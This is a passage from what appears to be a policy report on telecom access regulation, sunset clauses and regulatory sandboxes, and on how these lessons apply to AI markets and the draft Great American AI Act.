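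The FCC adopted a third version of the rules in February 2003 by a vote of three to two. This version treated a rival as impaired if lack of a network element created barriers likely to make entry uneconomic. The FCC presumed impairment for the switches that route household calls, but told state regulators to check each market and end the duty to lease switches where, for example, three competitors already served households with their own. In March 2004 the D.C. Circuit held that the FCC could not hand this decision to the states, and also overturned its nationwide finding on switches.

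The fourth version took effect in March 2005 and survived court review. It ended the duty to lease out household switches after a one-year transition and set numerical thresholds for ending the duty on some high-capacity lines. For one common type, the duty ended in any exchange that had at least 60,000 business lines and at least four competitors with their own fibre. The judges accepted these counts in 2006, although they are a crude measure of competition.

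Once an exchange had passed one of these thresholds, the duty never came back, even if competitors later left. The FCC had a similar problem with forbearance. In 2005 it ended several leasing duties in parts of Omaha, where the cable company Cox reached at least 75 per cent of customers, and predicted that the incumbent, Qwest, would keep offering reasonable terms. In 2010 it refused a similar request from Qwest for Phoenix, partly because that prediction had not come true.

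### Boom and collapse

While the FCC and the courts argued, hundreds of new local phone companies raised money, and many failed. Three of the best known, NorthPoint, Rhythms and Covad, leased loops to sell fast internet access. In August 2000 Verizon agreed to pay about $800 million for a majority stake in NorthPoint. Verizon withdrew in November, NorthPoint filed for bankruptcy in January 2001, and AT&T bought its equipment for $135 million in March. About 100,000 customers lost their connections. Rhythms and Covad went bankrupt in August 2001, though Covad survived. In July 2002 the FCC's chairman, Michael Powell, told a Senate committee that the whole telecom industry had lost about 500,000 jobs and $2 trillion in market value.

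Leasing rules can't explain all of this. Winstar and Teligent, which used their own radio links to bypass the incumbents' wires, also went bankrupt in the spring of 2001. Investors had financed far more capacity than customers wanted and then stopped lending to the industry.

The new entrants' share of the market kept rising through the crash. According to the FCC's local competition reports, they served 8.2 million lines at the end of 1999, or 4.3 per cent of the total, and 32.9 million at the end of 2004, or 18.5 per cent. About half of the 2004 lines came from companies that leased the whole network, chiefly the long-distance giants AT&T and MCI. This competition depended on the leasing rule. In July 2004, after the second D.C. Circuit defeat, AT&T announced that it would stop seeking new household customers. Within eighteen months the incumbents SBC and Verizon had bought AT&T and MCI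 respectively. Congress had meant leasing to help rivals start and then become unnecessary, but much of the competition for households disappeared when the duty to lease ended.

### Did leasing help or hurt?

Incumbents complained that the FCC's prices discouraged them from building. The agency based rents on what an efficient network would cost to build at current prices, so an incumbent that had spent $1,500 on a line might have to lease it at a rent based on a replacement cost of $1,000. Rivals replied that any other method would charge them for the incumbent's past waste. The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that the law allowed the FCC's method, but it did not decide how the method affected investment.

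*Regulation and Investment in Network Industries* (Michał Grajek and Lars-Hendrik Röller, 2012) followed more than 70 fixed-line operators in 20 European countries for ten years and compared their investment with an index of how strictly each country regulated access. Stricter regulation was associated with lower investment, both by individual operators and across the industry. Because regulators also respond to markets, the model treated regulation as partly an effect of investment. It found that regulators gave rivals more access when incumbents invested more, which gives incumbents that foresee this response a reason not to build.

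*Unbundling the Incumbent* (2015), by Mattia Nardotto, Tommaso Valletti and Frank Verboven, found a more favourable result in Britain. It compared local exchanges that rivals had entered with those they had not, using data from 2005 to 2009. Entry raised the share of households with broadband only in the early years, but it kept improving the quality of service afterwards because rivals put better equipment on the lines they leased. Competition from cable, which had no duty to lease its lines, improved both broadband take-up and quality.

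A third study, *Dynamic Entry and Investment in New Infrastructures* (2014) by Maya Bacache, Marc Bourreau and Germain Gaudin, tested the "ladder of investment" theory behind much European regulation. The theory holds that entrants move from reselling an incumbent's service to leasing its lines and finally to building their own. The study used half-yearly data from 15 European countries and found weak evidence that entrants moved from reselling to leasing lines, and no evidence that leasing led them to build new connections to homes.

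*Natural Experiments in U.S. Broadband Regulation* (Thomas Hazlett and Anil Caliskan, 2008) compares broadband over phone lines with cable broadband, which had never faced equivalent rules. Phone-line broadband grew faster after the FCC relaxed the rules on it in 2003 and 2005. Phone companies were also cutting prices and extending their networks at the time, so deregulation probably explains only part of the faster growth.

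These findings conflict less than they seem to. Nardotto and his colleagues measured the service customers received over an existing copper network, while Grajek and Röller measured what companies spent on networks in general. Leasing seems to have improved service quickly and reduced investment somewhat later. If AI clouds had to sell computing power on equal terms, the same trade-off would probably apply, and it would matter more because the industry is spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on new capacity.

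### A cap that ended after two reviews

Mobile phones need radio spectrum, and a company that holds most of it can keep rivals out. In 1994, before it auctioned a large new block, the FCC limited each company to 45 of the 180 megahertz available for mobile service in any area. The cap guaranteed room for at least four competitors, and the FCC did not have to predict who they would be.

The biennial review then worked roughly as Congress intended. In 1999 the FCC re-examined the cap and kept it, but raised it to 55 MHz in rural areas. In its next review, in November 2001, it concluded that competition had developed. About 91 per cent of Americans lived in counties with three or more mobile companies, and 75 per cent in counties with five or more. The FCC raised the cap to 55 MHz everywhere and abolished it from 1 January 2003. It then judged mergers one by one, using a spectrum threshold (70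 MHz at first) to decide which needed closer study.

Mergers soon followed. Cingular bought AT&T Wireless in 2004 and Sprint bought Nextel in 2005, cutting the number of nationwide companies from six to four. Verizon bought Alltel, the largest regional company, in January 2009. The FCC measured concentration in local mobile markets by adding the squares of the companies' market shares, so four equal companies would score 2,500. The average score rose from 2,151 in 2003 to 2,848 in 2008, but average revenue per minute of voice calls fell by about half. Case-by-case review had some effect, as AT&T gave up its purchase of T-Mobile in 2011 after the Justice Department sued. T-Mobile was then allowed to buy Sprint in 2020, leaving three nationwide companies.

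Falling prices don't prove that the mergers were harmless, since networks were becoming cheaper to run anyway. European mobile companies argue that mergers would help them invest more, but the EU's telecom regulators concluded from the cases they examined that this was unlikely, according to Telecompaper's *Berec report finds EU telco consolidation unlikely to boost investment*.

The decision to abolish the cap also relied on a questionable inference. The FCC cited the number of competitors as evidence that the cap was unnecessary, although the cap was one reason for that number. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation On Relevant Product and Service Markets* described the same problem in 2003, using the example of a rule that let households choose another company to carry their calls. It said that if household calls became competitive because of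 that rule, the regulator should study the consequences of removing the rule before doing so.

### Europe's three criteria

European law makes ex ante regulation of a telecom market depend on three criteria, all of which the market must meet. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2020/2245* (2020) explains them in detail:

- Entry barriers are high and likely to last. They may be structural, such as the cost of a second network, or legal, such as a limit on licences. A legal barrier likely to disappear within five years doesn't normally count.
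- The market doesn't tend towards effective competition within the period under review. A market with high barriers can still fail this test if, for instance, several networks behind the barrier are competing strongly.
- Competition law alone can't deal with the problem. This is likely when a regulator has to step in often or quickly.

The Commission lists the markets that it presumes meet all three criteria. Each national regulator then examines the listed markets in its own country, and can regulate one only if it finds a company there with significant market power, which means a dominant position. A regulator can also regulate a market that isn't on the list, but it has to prove that the three criteria hold there.

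The order of analysis also matters. Ecorys' *Future electronic communications markets subject to ex-ante regulation* (2013), a study for the Commission, describes the analysis as a cycle. A regulator starts with the retail market, where households and businesses buy. If that market is competitive without regulation, the regulator stops. If not, it moves to the wholesale input that rivals would find hardest to duplicate, imposes a duty there, and checks the retail market again before going further.

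### From eighteen markets to two

The list has shrunk at every revision.

| Year | Markets on the list | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 18 | First list |
| 2007 | 7 | Only one retail market left, access to the telephone network |
| 2014 | 5 | Telephone access and the wholesale service for starting calls removed |
| 2020 | 2 | Wholesale services for completing calls, and one form of broadband access, removed |

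An annex to the governing directive had largely fixed the 18 markets of 2003, as ETNO, the incumbents' trade association, pointed out, so they were not an independent finding about competition. They also required a great deal of work from national regulators, which had notified the Commission of more than 600 draft measures by 2007 (European Commission, 2007).

In 2014 the European Commission removed telephone access from its list of markets that might need regulation. EUbusiness' *Telecoms* (2014) attributes this to people making calls over the internet and on mobile phones, and buying bundles in which the fixed telephone mattered least. It also explains that the Commission kept the markets for completing calls because each network has a monopoly on calls to its own customers, which new competitors would not end.

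Those markets left the list in 2020 without becoming competitive, because the EU had decided to cap the charge directly across all member states and regulators no longer needed a market analysis to control it. Broadband access at a central point left the list because rivals could increasingly serve customers by other routes, including leasing local lines, which regulators still controlled. The list therefore shrank partly because of competition and partly because regulation had moved elsewhere.

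National practice has changed more slowly than the Commission's list. In September 2025, 22 of the 27 member states still found significant market power in wholesale local access, the leasing of lines to customers' homes. Five had withdrawn regulation entirely. Thirteen still regulated the central broadband market, which the Commission had removed from the list in 2020. These figures come from BEREC (2025), the body of European telecom regulators. Its members might lose work if regulation ended, but 11 of the 22 had limited their findings to parts of the country, which suggests regulators do reduce regulation where rivals build networks.

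Europe's system can also bring regulation back. Romania's regulator had found local access competitive since 2015. In January 2026 the Commission registered a draft analysis that split the country into four areas and found that one was no longer competitive (BEREC, 2026). The American exchanges that had passed the 2005 thresholds could not have returned to regulation in this way.

### Markets too new to test

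The three criteria require a forecast, and the 2020 list covers markets where the Commission expected barriers to last five to ten years. Recital 19 of the Recommendation addresses newly emerging markets, which it describes as so novel that regulators find it hard to predict demand, entry or supply, and therefore hard to apply the criteria. It says that, to promote innovation, regulators should not impose "inappropriate" ex ante duties in these markets, but that they should prevent the leading company from shutting rivals out (foreclosure).

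The exemption for new markets is narrower than it looks, because an incremental upgrade to an existing network rarely creates a new market, and a company must show that neither customers nor suppliers could readily substitute an existing product. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation on relevant product and service markets* (2007) was more generous to market leaders. It protected new markets from inappropriate duties "even if there is a first mover advantage", a phrase missing from the 2020 text. ETNO, the incumbents' trade association, had asked the Commission to go further and state that ex ante regulation would not apply to new markets at all.

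In 2007, while Deutsche Telekom was building a faster broadband network, the German parliament changed its telecom law so that new markets would normally be exempt from regulation. In December 2009, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this broke EU law because it restricted the discretion of national regulators, who had to judge each market themselves. Regulators could still choose to leave a new market unregulated.

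A regulator that can't forecast entry or demand will also struggle to tell whether a market leader is foreclosing rivals or simply winning. Recital 19 gives no test for this and no date by which a market stops being new.

### What the Digital Networks Act would change

In January 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Networks Act, a single regulation for the whole EU that would replace the directives each country writes into its own law. It would keep the three criteria and the search for significant market power, and it would also rank the remedies. Oxera's *Decoding the Digital Networks Act* lists transparency and equal treatment first, then access to physical infrastructure such as ducts, then a standard EU access product, and price controls last. A regulator would have to justify each step to a stronger remedy.

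The Commission would no longer have to publish a list of markets, though it would still study trends regularly. It also proposes that national reviews finish within one year. BEREC (2026) objects to both changes. Without a list, a national regulator would have to prove for itself that a market meets the three criteria and defend the result in court. Reviews usually take two to three years, because regulators have to gather data, define markets, choose remedies and consult, and companies can submit new information until the end.

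Both sides are still lobbying over the Digital Networks Act. Michał Kobosko, Parliament's lead member on the bill, had proposed his changes by late October 2026. In *The Digital Networks Act's Wrong Turn*, published on a technology-industry site, Stecher (2026) complains that these changes extend old telecom duties to new companies. Telecompaper's *Altnets form DNA Europe lobby group to preserve wholesale network access* reports that smaller network operators have formed a group to keep regulated access.

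### The three criteria applied to AI

No regulator has run this test on AI. The exercise below uses the market figures given earlier, and its answers are provisional.

| Layer | Lasting entry barriers? | Tending towards competition? | Competition law enough? | Missing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Probably yes. Few companies can design or make them | Unclear. Google's chips now compete with Nvidia's | Doubtful if rivals need supply quickly | Current shares, including chips that companies make for themselves |
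| Cloud | Probably yes. Data centres are costly and customers seldom switch | Unclear | Doubtful for the same reason | Shares of AI computing alone, and the terms of contracts with AI developers |
| Models | High cost at the frontier, much lower for followers | Probably yes at present | Unknown | Customer shares, total research costs, and the lead of models that developers withhold |

Followers catch up within months and prices are falling. On this evidence the model layer fails the test, which requires a market to meet all three criteria. That conclusion would change if the leading laboratories began to widen their lead, or if research costs rather than training costs turned out to be the real barrier.

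Chips and cloud are closer to meeting the criteria. The strongest evidence on cloud comes from Britain, where the Competition and Markets Authority found in July 2025 that fewer than 1 per cent of customers switched provider each year. That figure covers cloud services in general, though, and a laboratory that rents computing power for training may bargain harder and switch more easily than a company that runs its payroll on a cloud service.

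European regulators would probably not examine the markets for chips or cloud computing. Their method begins with the retail market, and if the chatbots and AI services that people buy are competitive without regulation, they have no reason to look at the inputs. Narechania and Sitaraman would say this order is backwards, because control of chips and cloud will decide which model developers survive. The European method does require regulators to consider future competition as well as today's prices, but they can't predict it reliably for AI.

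Even defining the market would be hard. Telecom regulators ask whether customers would switch to another product if the price rose by 5 to 10 per cent. The OECD's price figures for AI models imply a fall of almost 6 per cent a month. That fall would offset a 5 per cent rise within a month, so a regulator could hardly observe how customers reacted to it. Regulators could try the test on chips, where products last longer and buyers sign large contracts, if the companies had to hand over their data.

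The speed of the market also makes periodic review difficult for AI models. The leading companies would change several times during a review that took two to three years, and even the one-year limit in the Digital Networks Act would be slow. Chips and data centres change more slowly, so periodic review suits them better.

AI models come closest to what recital 19 calls a newly emerging market. Cloud computing fits less well, because adding AI chips to an existing data centre looks more like an upgrade than a new market. A regulator that followed the recital would leave model prices and access terms alone and watch for foreclosure by companies that sell both computing power and models. It would check whether a cloud company had refused capacity to rival developers, charged them more than its own AI division, or demanded exclusivity. Most contracts between cloud companies and developers are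 private, so the regulator would first need the power to see them.

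## Do sunset clauses make lawmakers look again?

When telecom regulators failed to finish a review, the old duty usually stayed in force. A sunset clause reverses that default, so the people who want to keep a rule have to make their case again.

Three American laws of the 1990s used expiry dates in different ways. In 1992 Congress banned certain exclusive contracts for cable television channels. In October 1998 it passed the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which stopped states and cities from taxing internet access. The same month it passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which made it illegal to break digital locks on copyrighted works, such as DVD encryption, but allowed temporary exemptions.

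| | Cable contracts | Internet taxes | Copyright exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What expires | A ban on companies | A ban on state and local taxes | A permission for users |
| Term | Ten years, then five, then five | Three years at first | Three years |
| Who decides | The FCC | Congress | The Librarian of Congress, advised by the head of the Copyright Office |
| Test for renewal | Still "necessary" to protect competition and diversity | A majority vote | The lock hinders lawful uses |
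| Who has to make the case | Supporters of the ban | Supporters of the tax ban | People who want the exemption |
| If nobody acts | Exclusive contracts become legal, subject to complaints | States may tax | Breaking the lock is illegal again |

A long sunset period gives evidence time to accumulate but leaves a mistaken rule in place longer. Ten years was defensible for cable, where rivals had to launch satellites or string wires before they could compete. It would be far too long for AI models, where the number of developers has multiplied in little more than two years.

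Congress can rewrite a law when renewing it, but it has little time and often puts renewals into large bills on other subjects. An agency can hold a proper inquiry, and courts can check its reasons, but the agency has to apply whatever test Congress gave it.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is mixed, because a doubtful rule then ends if supporters have to show that it is needed but survives if opponents have to show that it isn't.

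An expiry date also needs consequences. The ten-year limit on Europe's consent for MON 810 maize turned out to have none. At the other extreme, a rule can lapse suddenly with nothing to replace it. As a middle course, lawmakers can arrange for a weaker rule or general law to take over.

### The case for temporary laws, and the replies

Jacob Gersen, an American law professor, set out the theory in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). Passing a permanent statute takes a lot of political effort, but keeping it takes almost none, because its opponents would need a new majority to repeal it. An expiry date spreads the effort over time. Opponents have less reason to fight at the start, since they will get another chance, and supporters have to assemble a second majority later to renew the law. Meanwhile, lawmakers can learn whether the policy worked. Gersen thought this especially useful for newly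 recognised risks, where the first response is most likely to be wrong.

Roberta Romano of Yale Law School applied a similar argument to finance in *Regulating in the Dark* (2012). She argued that Congress tends to pass major financial laws just after a crisis, when it knows little about what went wrong, and that it turns to existing proposals. Checks and balances then make the mistakes hard to correct. Her leading example was the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Romano proposed that such laws, and the regulations under them, expire after a set number of years unless Congress renewed them.

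John Coates of Harvard Law School read the same history differently, arguing in *The Goals and Promise of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2007) that the Act's costs were already falling, its benefits would take longer to appear, and reformers should improve how regulators applied it instead of repealing it. Regulators did so that year, when the board that oversees auditors replaced its standard for auditing companies' internal controls with a less demanding one. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted small public companies from that audit. Neither change needed an expiry date, although both came after years of complaints from companies.

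Coates later examined six financial rules in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulation* (2015) and concluded that nobody could yet put precise, reliable figures on their benefits. If so, a sunset clause that required such figures would remove good rules along with bad ones. A review can only use the available evidence, which may be expert judgement.

John Coffee of Columbia Law School objected to sunset clauses on political grounds in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012). Voters follow finance for a short time after a crash, while banks follow it all the time. A rule that comes up for renewal five years later will therefore have few of its former supporters left, while its opponents will be as strong as ever. The problem is worse for rules against rare disasters, because when they work, nothing happens, and opponents can cite the quiet years as evidence that the rules are unnecessary.

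The objection is weaker for rules that protect competitors, because the competitors will lobby for renewal, but that lobbying creates a different problem. Rebecca Kysar's *The Sun Also Rises* (2006) describes how expiring tax breaks let politicians collect support from the same companies at every renewal. The US research tax credit began in 1981 as a temporary measure. Congress extended it more than a dozen times, once let it lapse for a year without covering the gap retroactively, and made it permanent only in 2015.

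Companies also find it harder to plan around a temporary rule. Suppose that a small cloud company can spend 100 on equipment that will earn 25 a year for eight years, but only while a rule guarantees it access to a larger company's network. Under a permanent rule it earns 200. Under a three-year rule it can count on only 75, so, leaving interest aside, the investment makes sense only if the chance of renewal for the other five years is above 20 per cent. Under a one-year rule it can count on only 25, and the chance of renewal for the other seven years has to be above about 43 per cent. A short term can therefore deter the entry that the rule is meant to encourage.

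### A ban that expired at the third attempt

In 1992 cable companies served more than 95 per cent of American households that paid for multichannel television, and they had stakes in over half of the national cable networks. A cable company that owned a popular channel could refuse to supply it to a satellite company, so customers who wanted it would have to stay with cable. In areas that cable served, Congress barred cable companies from signing exclusive contracts with channels they had stakes in, unless the FCC approved a particular contract as in the public interest. The ban covered only channels that reached cable companies by satellite, and it was to end on 5 October 2002 unless the FCC found it still necessary.

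At each review the FCC asked whether, without the ban, cable companies would have an incentive to withhold channels, and whether doing so could harm competition. The incentive depends on how much of the market the owner serves. Suppose a channel earns its owner $1 a month for every satellite subscriber who can watch it, and the owner makes $20 a month from each household that switches to its cable service. If the owner's cables reach every home that could receive the channel, withholding it is profitable once more than one in 20 satellite subscribers switches. If they reach only a quarter of those homes, more than one in five satellite subscribers in that quarter must switch, because the owner still loses $1 a month on every satellite subscriber. The incentive is therefore strongest for local channels, above all regional sports networks, whose audience may live almost entirely in the owner's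 territory.

The FCC renewed the ban for five years in 2002. Cable's share of subscribers had fallen to 78 per cent and satellite's had grown to 18 per cent. But *Implementation of the Cable Television Consumer Protection and Competition Act of 1992* (2002), the FCC's order, found that cable companies still had the means and the motive to favour themselves. The agency also rejected proposals to narrow the ban to particular channels or places. Satellite companies wanted the renewal, and so did the American Cable Association, which represented small cable companies and warned that they could lose over a third of their satellite-delivered channels without it.

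By the next review, in 2007, cable's share was about 67 per cent. The FCC renewed the ban for another five years but told cable's rivals to prepare for the ban to end, for instance by investing in their own channels. The D.C. Circuit upheld the renewal and said it expected the FCC to give heavy weight next time to Congress's intention that the ban eventually lapse.

The FCC let the ban lapse on 5 October 2012, when cable's share was 57.4 per cent. Not counting channels that Comcast controlled, one of the 20 national channels with the highest prime-time ratings was tied to a cable company, down from seven in 2007. Corporate deals explain much of that fall. Time Warner had separated from its cable business in 2009, so HBO and CNN no longer belonged to a cable company, and Comcast had just sold its stake in the A&E channels.

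Comcast had bought control of NBC Universal in 2011 on condition that it keep supplying its channels to rivals until January 2018. That condition covered about 30 national channels and 14 regional sports networks, so the FCC could let the general ban expire while a separate temporary rule still bound the largest cable company.

The case for ending the ban was not overwhelming. Cable companies still dominated many local markets, and their systems had become more concentrated in particular regions since 2007. Opponents of the ban might well have lost if they had needed to show that it was unnecessary. But in its *Program Access Rules* (2012), the FCC treated the sunset clause as creating a presumption that the ban would end, and rejected the argument that cable companies had to disprove the need for the ban.

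Letting the ban end was also easier because a rival could still complain about a particular contract. The FCC would presume that an exclusive deal for a cable-owned regional sports network was harmful unless the cable company showed otherwise. The FCC also set a six-month target for deciding complaints that a company had refused to supply a channel. Selling a channel to some competitors in an area but not to others remained unlawful unless the owner had a legitimate business reason.

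The sunset clause made regulators review the ban three times in ten years and eventually removed it. But the ban lasted twice as long as Congress had planned, and it ended only when the statutory wording was clear, a court expected results and an acceptable substitute was available.

### The evidence that a long-standing rule removes

In 2012 the FCC admitted that, because the ban had applied since 1992, "it is difficult to obtain specific factual evidence" of what would happen without it, so it relied partly on economic theory and prediction. This problem gets worse the longer a rule is in force, because the added evidence is still only about the market with the rule.

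Even cable's falling share of subscribers was ambiguous, since satellite companies might now have been able to compete unaided or might still have depended on the channels the ban guaranteed them. The FCC had faced the same difficulty when it cited the number of mobile companies as a reason to end the spectrum cap.

The best evidence came from a gap in the law. The ban covered only channels delivered by satellite, so a cable company could legally withhold a channel that it delivered over land lines, and some did. Cablevision withheld the high-definition versions of two New York sports channels from AT&T and Verizon, which had to file complaints with the FCC. Of the country's 108 regional sports networks, 24 were cable-owned and delivered by land, which gave the FCC a small sample of how cable companies behaved without the ban. The sample wasn't random, since a company that wanted to withhold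 a channel had a reason to deliver it by land.

Congress did not design that gap as an experiment, but a government could design one that way. It could exempt one region, one product or some smaller companies from a temporary rule and compare the results before deciding whether to renew it. People in the exempt group would go without protection in the meantime, which is easier to accept with a rule about television channels than with a safety rule meant to prevent an irreversible accident.

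### A three-year tax ban that became permanent

The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred new state and local taxes on internet access for three years, along with taxes that singled out online commerce. States that already taxed internet access could continue. Congress also created a commission to study the question. The commission reported in 2000 but could not reach the two-thirds majority it needed to make formal recommendations.

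Congress extended the ban in 2001, 2004 and 2007. It lapsed in November 2003 for just over a year, but the 2004 extension was retroactive, so the lapse had little lasting effect. From late 2014 Congress passed a series of short extensions in spending bills. In February 2016 it made the ban permanent in a customs enforcement law, which also set the exception for states with older taxes to end in the middle of 2020.

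Lawmakers had looked at the ban several times, changing its definition of internet access in 2004 and 2007 as broadband spread, so the renewals were not pure habit. But the ban was originally meant to protect a young industry, and by 2016 that industry included some of the largest companies in the world. There was also little evidence that the ban was needed. Because it exempted older state taxes, the GAO could compare states, and *Broadband Deployment Is Extensive throughout the United States* (2006) found that taxing internet access had at most a weak effect on whether households bought broadband.

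Politics explains the outcome better than the evidence does. Every household with an internet connection gained a little from the ban, and internet companies gained a lot. State and local governments lost revenue, but few members of Congress wanted to vote for what opponents would call a tax on the internet. Letting the ban expire was therefore unpopular, whereas few television viewers had an opinion about exclusive cable contracts.

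The ban on safety rules for private spaceflight has followed a similar course. Congress first set it to end in 2012 and has since extended it more than once, most recently to the start of 2028. Both laws stopped a government from making rules, and in both cases the industry that benefited asked for more time.

### Exemptions that start again every three years

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act puts the burden on people who need to break a digital lock for a lawful purpose. Every three years, they can ask for an exemption. The Copyright Office takes evidence and makes a recommendation, and the Librarian of Congress decides. Each exemption lapses after three years.

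For most of the system's history, applicants had to prove their case from scratch each time, even if nobody opposed it. In 2010 the Copyright Office recommended against renewing an exemption that let blind people use screen readers on locked e-books, because the applicants had not supplied enough new evidence. The Librarian renewed it anyway. In 2012 the Librarian let an exemption for unlocking newly bought mobile phones lapse, which put customers who wanted to take a phone to another network at legal risk. More than 114,000 people signed a petition, the White House supported them, and Congress restored the exemption by statute in 2014.

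The Copyright Office has since made renewal easier. Starting with the 2018 round, an applicant could file a short statement that the need continued, and the office would recommend renewal unless somebody raised a serious objection. That year it renewed every exemption from the previous round. This saves much wasted effort, but it brings the system closer to the usual arrangement, in which a policy continues until someone objects.

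In the round that ended in October 2024, applicants asked for a new exemption to protect researchers who bypass a generative AI model's technical safeguards to test it for bias and other harmful behaviour. The Copyright Office recognised the value of the research but recommended against an exemption, concluding that the main obstacles were companies' terms of service and their power to suspend researchers' accounts. The Librarian accepted the recommendation.

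A fixed schedule made the office consider a new technology soon after the question arose, which Congress might not have done. But the statute let the office decide only whether the ban on breaking locks was the obstacle. If companies' contracts were the real obstacle, reviews every three years would not remove it.

### Reviewing everything on a schedule

American states have tested sunset clauses on a much larger scale. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and by about 1981 some three dozen states had laws that closed agencies or licensing boards on a set date unless the legislature renewed them. Richard Kearney's survey of the results, *Sunset* (1990), found that about a dozen of those states had since repealed or suspended their laws. Reviews took legislators and officials a lot of time, and legislatures seldom closed an important agency.

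Texas, which has kept its system since 1977, is the usual success story. A commission of ten legislators and two members of the public, with its own professional staff, reviews most agencies about every twelve years. By its own count, the state has abolished about 40 agencies and merged about 50 others. Many of the agencies it kept came out with different powers or new management rules, which may be the more important result. The legislature has to pass a bill to keep an agency open, and legislators can attach other reforms to it.

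Occupational licensing is a harder test because licence holders have a strong interest in keeping newcomers out. Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons, in *The De-licensing of Occupations in the United States* (2015), found only eight cases in 40 years of a state removing a licensing requirement. Some reviews recommended removal, but the licensed workers objected and legislators usually kept the requirement.

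These figures don't show what share of unneeded rules lawmakers drop, which was the number that mattered in the earlier worked example, because nobody knows how many of the surviving agencies and licences were unnecessary. Even so, the licensing record suggests that lawmakers are unlikely to drop more than two-thirds of unneeded rules where an organised group benefits from them. The odds are better where there are organised interests on both sides, as there were with cable contracts, and where professional staff prepare the decision.

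### A temporary ban on state AI laws

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act for comment before formally introducing a bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). For three years, it would preempt state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* contrasts this preemption with the much broader ten-year moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025.

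A sunset on preemption ends a ban on state rules, which changes who benefits if Congress does nothing. Companies have fewer duties after an ordinary rule expires, but they may have more after preemption expires because states can regulate again. State laws that federal law displaces usually remain on the books, and courts generally treat them as enforceable again once the preemption ends. The companies that dislike state rules would therefore have reason to seek renewal, as internet companies did under the Internet Tax Freedom Act.

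The House draft complicates this because, as DLA Piper's law-firm analysis *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes, its new federal duties would also sunset after three years. Those duties would require large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, report serious incidents and hire licensed auditors. If Congress did nothing, the federal duties would end and the states would regain their power at the same time. People who want federal oversight and companies that want protection from state laws would each lose something, which might push both towards a new agreement. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) similarly argues that the expiry date would force Congress to stay engaged.

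That balance depends on Congress renewing the duties and the preemption together. The two have the same term, but Congress could extend one without the other, and the history of the internet tax ban suggests that a popular ban can be extended through an unrelated bill. Lawmakers could guard against this by making the preemption last only while the federal duties are in force.

Three years would also give Congress little to review. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body in the Commerce Department, would have to write rules for auditors and license them before audits could start. If that took 18 months, there would be time for three rounds of the twice-yearly audits before the law expired. Congress would need to start its review well before then, perhaps after only one round. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the draft would build substantial new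 government machinery and then dismantle it soon afterwards. Skilled auditors and officials may not want jobs that could disappear in three years.

Making the federal duties last longer than the preemption would help with both problems. The audits would have time to produce evidence, and the states would regain their power before the federal duties expired. Companies would object, with some reason, that they might then face federal and state duties at once.

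The reach of the preemption is uncertain. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte) states that it would leave alone general laws, common-law claims and laws on the use or deployment of AI. But *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) argues that courts would probably look at what a state law does, not at how lawmakers describe it. In a 2012 case, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same logic, a state law on child safety in chatbots might fail if obeying it required a company to train its model differently.

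Bullock calls the draft's federal provisions the best proposed so far but thinks the bill would do more harm than good as written. He thinks the greater loss would be the state laws that would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when the risks may be clearer. He fears that Congress would keep a framework designed in 2026 in place indefinitely. An expiry date is supposed to prevent that, so his worry makes sense only if the date is likely to be extended or if three years is too long for AI, both of which are plausible. He would accept a narrower exchange in which federal audit and reporting duties replaced only the state laws on the same subjects.

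The preemption would also remove evidence, as the cable ban did. California's frontier AI law had been in force for only five months when the draft appeared. If states could not enforce laws on AI development for three years, Congress would have little new experience of state regulation to draw on when it decided whether to continue the ban. Exempting existing laws, as the Internet Tax Freedom Act did with older taxes, would preserve some of that evidence, but comparisons between states would be rough because a California law on model development affects products sold in every state.

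Neither this draft nor its Senate counterpart had become law by early December 2026. In July, House members turned the audit and transparency provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a stronger bill. It would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relies on a Reuters report. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws, but the senators had published no text, so outsiders could not tell how broad the override would be or whether it would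 expire.

By the end of September the Senate talks had stalled. Cruz said a committee could now take up the bill only in the lame-duck session, between the November election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

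## What do regulatory sandboxes teach the regulators who run them?

A government that reviews an expiring rule seldom has evidence of what the market would do without it. A regulatory sandbox can provide some, because the regulator relaxes or clarifies a rule for a few firms and watches what happens. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates Britain's financial firms, opened the first one in June 2016 for financial technology, or fintech. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) counted 73 sandboxes in 57 countries by 2021.

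Regulators say they run sandboxes to help firms bring new products to market and to learn which rules need changing. Most of the research measures only how much sandboxes help firms.

### From application to exit report

The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) describes a procedure that many other countries have copied with variations.

1. A firm applies. It has to show that its product is new, belongs in the British financial market, would benefit consumers, needs a live trial and is ready for one.
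2. The FCA decides whom to admit and gives each firm a case officer. At first it admitted firms in groups, with two six-month test periods a year.
3. The firm and the case officer agree a test plan, which covers the scale of the trial, the safeguards, and how to shut the trial down at any point with little harm to customers.
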